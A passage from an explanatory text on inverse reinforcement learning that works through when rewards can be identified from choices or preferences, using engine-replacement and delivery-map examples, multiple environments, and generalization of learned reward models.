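The two equations have the solution x = −15 and y = 85. This reward gives the same Q as the true one in the old environment, but makes replacement look profitable in the new one. A solution exists for any target, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations. By the theorem, if an action's transition probabilities change, data that depend on the reward only through Q place no constraint on its average reward in the new environment. This applies to the manager's choices and to the judgements of people who go by regret.

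The example also shows that the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a small change in the environment causes a large error only if the two rewards differ greatly. With a ten-point change in the workshop's success rate, the rewards had to differ by 100 to move the average by 10. With a one-point change, they would have had to differ by 1,000. If an analyst knows that the learned reward for replacing an engine varies by at most 20 with the outcome, and that the true reward doesn't vary with it, a ten-point change can cause an error of at most 2. A learning method that favors small or smooth rewards would also be unlikely to assign 85 to a failed repair, though nothing in the data supports favoring such rewards.

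The result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, x and y must be equal, and Q determines the reward. But choices don't determine Q, and potential shaping is still possible. An analyst therefore needs one assumption to rule out rewards like −15 and 85, and another to choose h.

Judges who add up rewards and compare clips of every length could settle the first point, because they see whether the replacement worked. Their answers would show that a failed replacement is worth −5, not 85. But their answers don't determine the reward for a transition that was impossible when they watched, so these judges couldn't have helped with a workshop that had never failed before.

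### Observing the same goal in two environments

Data from a second environment can help identify a reward when data from the first are not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent's choices follow the softmax and it has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, its choices in both determine that reward up to a constant.

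The old and new workshops differ enough to determine V(low) − V(high). After the change, the manager keeps 99.3% of fresh engines and 88.1% of worn ones. The log-odds of keeping are 5 and 2, which are the differences in immediate reward between keeping and replacing at each mileage. Before the change, the log-odds were 2.92 and −0.08, so they rose by 2.08 at both mileages. This increase must equal γ · (V(low) − V(high)), so V(low) − V(high) = 2.32.

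One more step compares the two mileages. Keeping an engine led to high mileage from both states, so before the change

V(low) − V(high) = r(low,keep) − r(high,keep) − log 0.949 + log 0.479

The logarithms contribute −0.68, so the reward for keeping a fresh engine must be 3 higher than the reward for keeping a worn one. The analyst now knows every difference between the four rewards. The analyst also has a small check on the assumptions, because the two mileages must give the same value for V(low) − V(high). If they don't, some assumption is wrong.

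What counts as sufficiently different? *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if someone can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment, shape it with another in the second, and get the same new reward both times. (Constant potentials don't count, since they only shift every reward equally.)

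Two environments are not enough on their own. In the bus example with three mileage states, suppose a second depot differs only in that its busier routes sometimes take a fresh engine straight to high mileage instead of middle. Comparing the depots shows how much more a middle-mileage bus is worth than a high-mileage one, but not what a low-mileage bus is worth. An analyst can give low mileage any potential and the other two states zero, and the shaped reward will be the same at both depots.

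The agents can differ in patience rather than surroundings. Cao and colleagues show that two distinct discount factors can be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who share a reward but face different transition rules, different discount factors or both. In the two-state example, a second manager with γ = 0 doesn't care what he will have next month, so he would choose as if the workshop had stopped restoring engines, and his log-odds would also be 5 and 2. But the analyst has to know both discount factors.

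The more serious assumption is that the agent knows how the environment has changed. If nobody tells the manager about the worn engines, he will keep engines at the same rates as before, 94.9% and 47.9%. The analyst will conclude that V(low) − V(high) = 0 and that the rewards are the log-probabilities, up to a constant. The check will still pass, because the log-odds have changed by the same amount, zero, at both mileages. The noise scale and the reward must also stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when the second environment is another depot with another manager.

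Skalse and colleagues also recommend combining environments, since most kinds of data from one environment leave similar gaps. This may be easier with judges than with managers, because an experimenter can show the same judge clips from both workshops and explain the difference. In the new workshop, a judge who goes by regret would put replacement behind keeping by 5 and 2, which are the reward differences that were hidden in the old workshop.

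### Learned rewards on new maps

Knox and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from human preferences on the original map of the delivery game would work on other maps. They estimated rewards from batches of preferences, ranging from about 18 to all 1,812, then used each set of rewards to plan routes on 100 random maps where roads, coins, sheep and the destination kept the same payoffs.

Rewards estimated under the regret model did as well as or better than those estimated under partial return. The largest differences were with batches of about 90 and 360 preferences, where partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often. The differences in average performance were not statistically significant at any batch size, so the test gives little reason to prefer either model for new maps.

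Knox and colleagues used the six estimated payoffs as rewards here, not the advantages. A reward built from six payoffs cannot include a potential that varies from cell to cell, so the choice of features removed most of the ambiguity before anyone gave an answer. The result therefore doesn't show that regret judgements themselves carry over to new environments.

A table of advantages, by contrast, can become wrong when the destination moves. Driving east from some cell may have zero regret because the destination lies to the east, but on a map with the destination in the west, a van following the same entry would go the wrong way. Knox and colleagues note that a separate reward for each transition could represent any reward function on a small map but wouldn't generalize to other tasks with the same underlying payoffs.

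Larger applications also rely heavily on features. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they trade off traffic, distance and hills, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A hill is equally steep for every driver, so a preference about hills can apply to a trip that nobody has taken. However, success on new trips along roads that work as before is mainly evidence of good generalization. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if, for example, a toll changed where the traffic goes.

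The same distinction applies to tests of chatbot reward models. If a model misjudges answers in an unfamiliar style, the cause may be ordinary generalization error, and comparisons of answers in that style should help. The finding that log-ratio rewards can rely on superficial wording is probably an example of this error. But if the scores are advantages and the consequences of a reply have changed, more comparisons from the old setting won't help. A test for that problem has to keep the prompt and replies fixed and change only what happens next. A developer could show raters the printer complaint with the same two replies, and tell half of them that the user can't write back. If those raters switch to the guess, the original score for the question depended on the user being able to answer it, which the new service doesn't allow.
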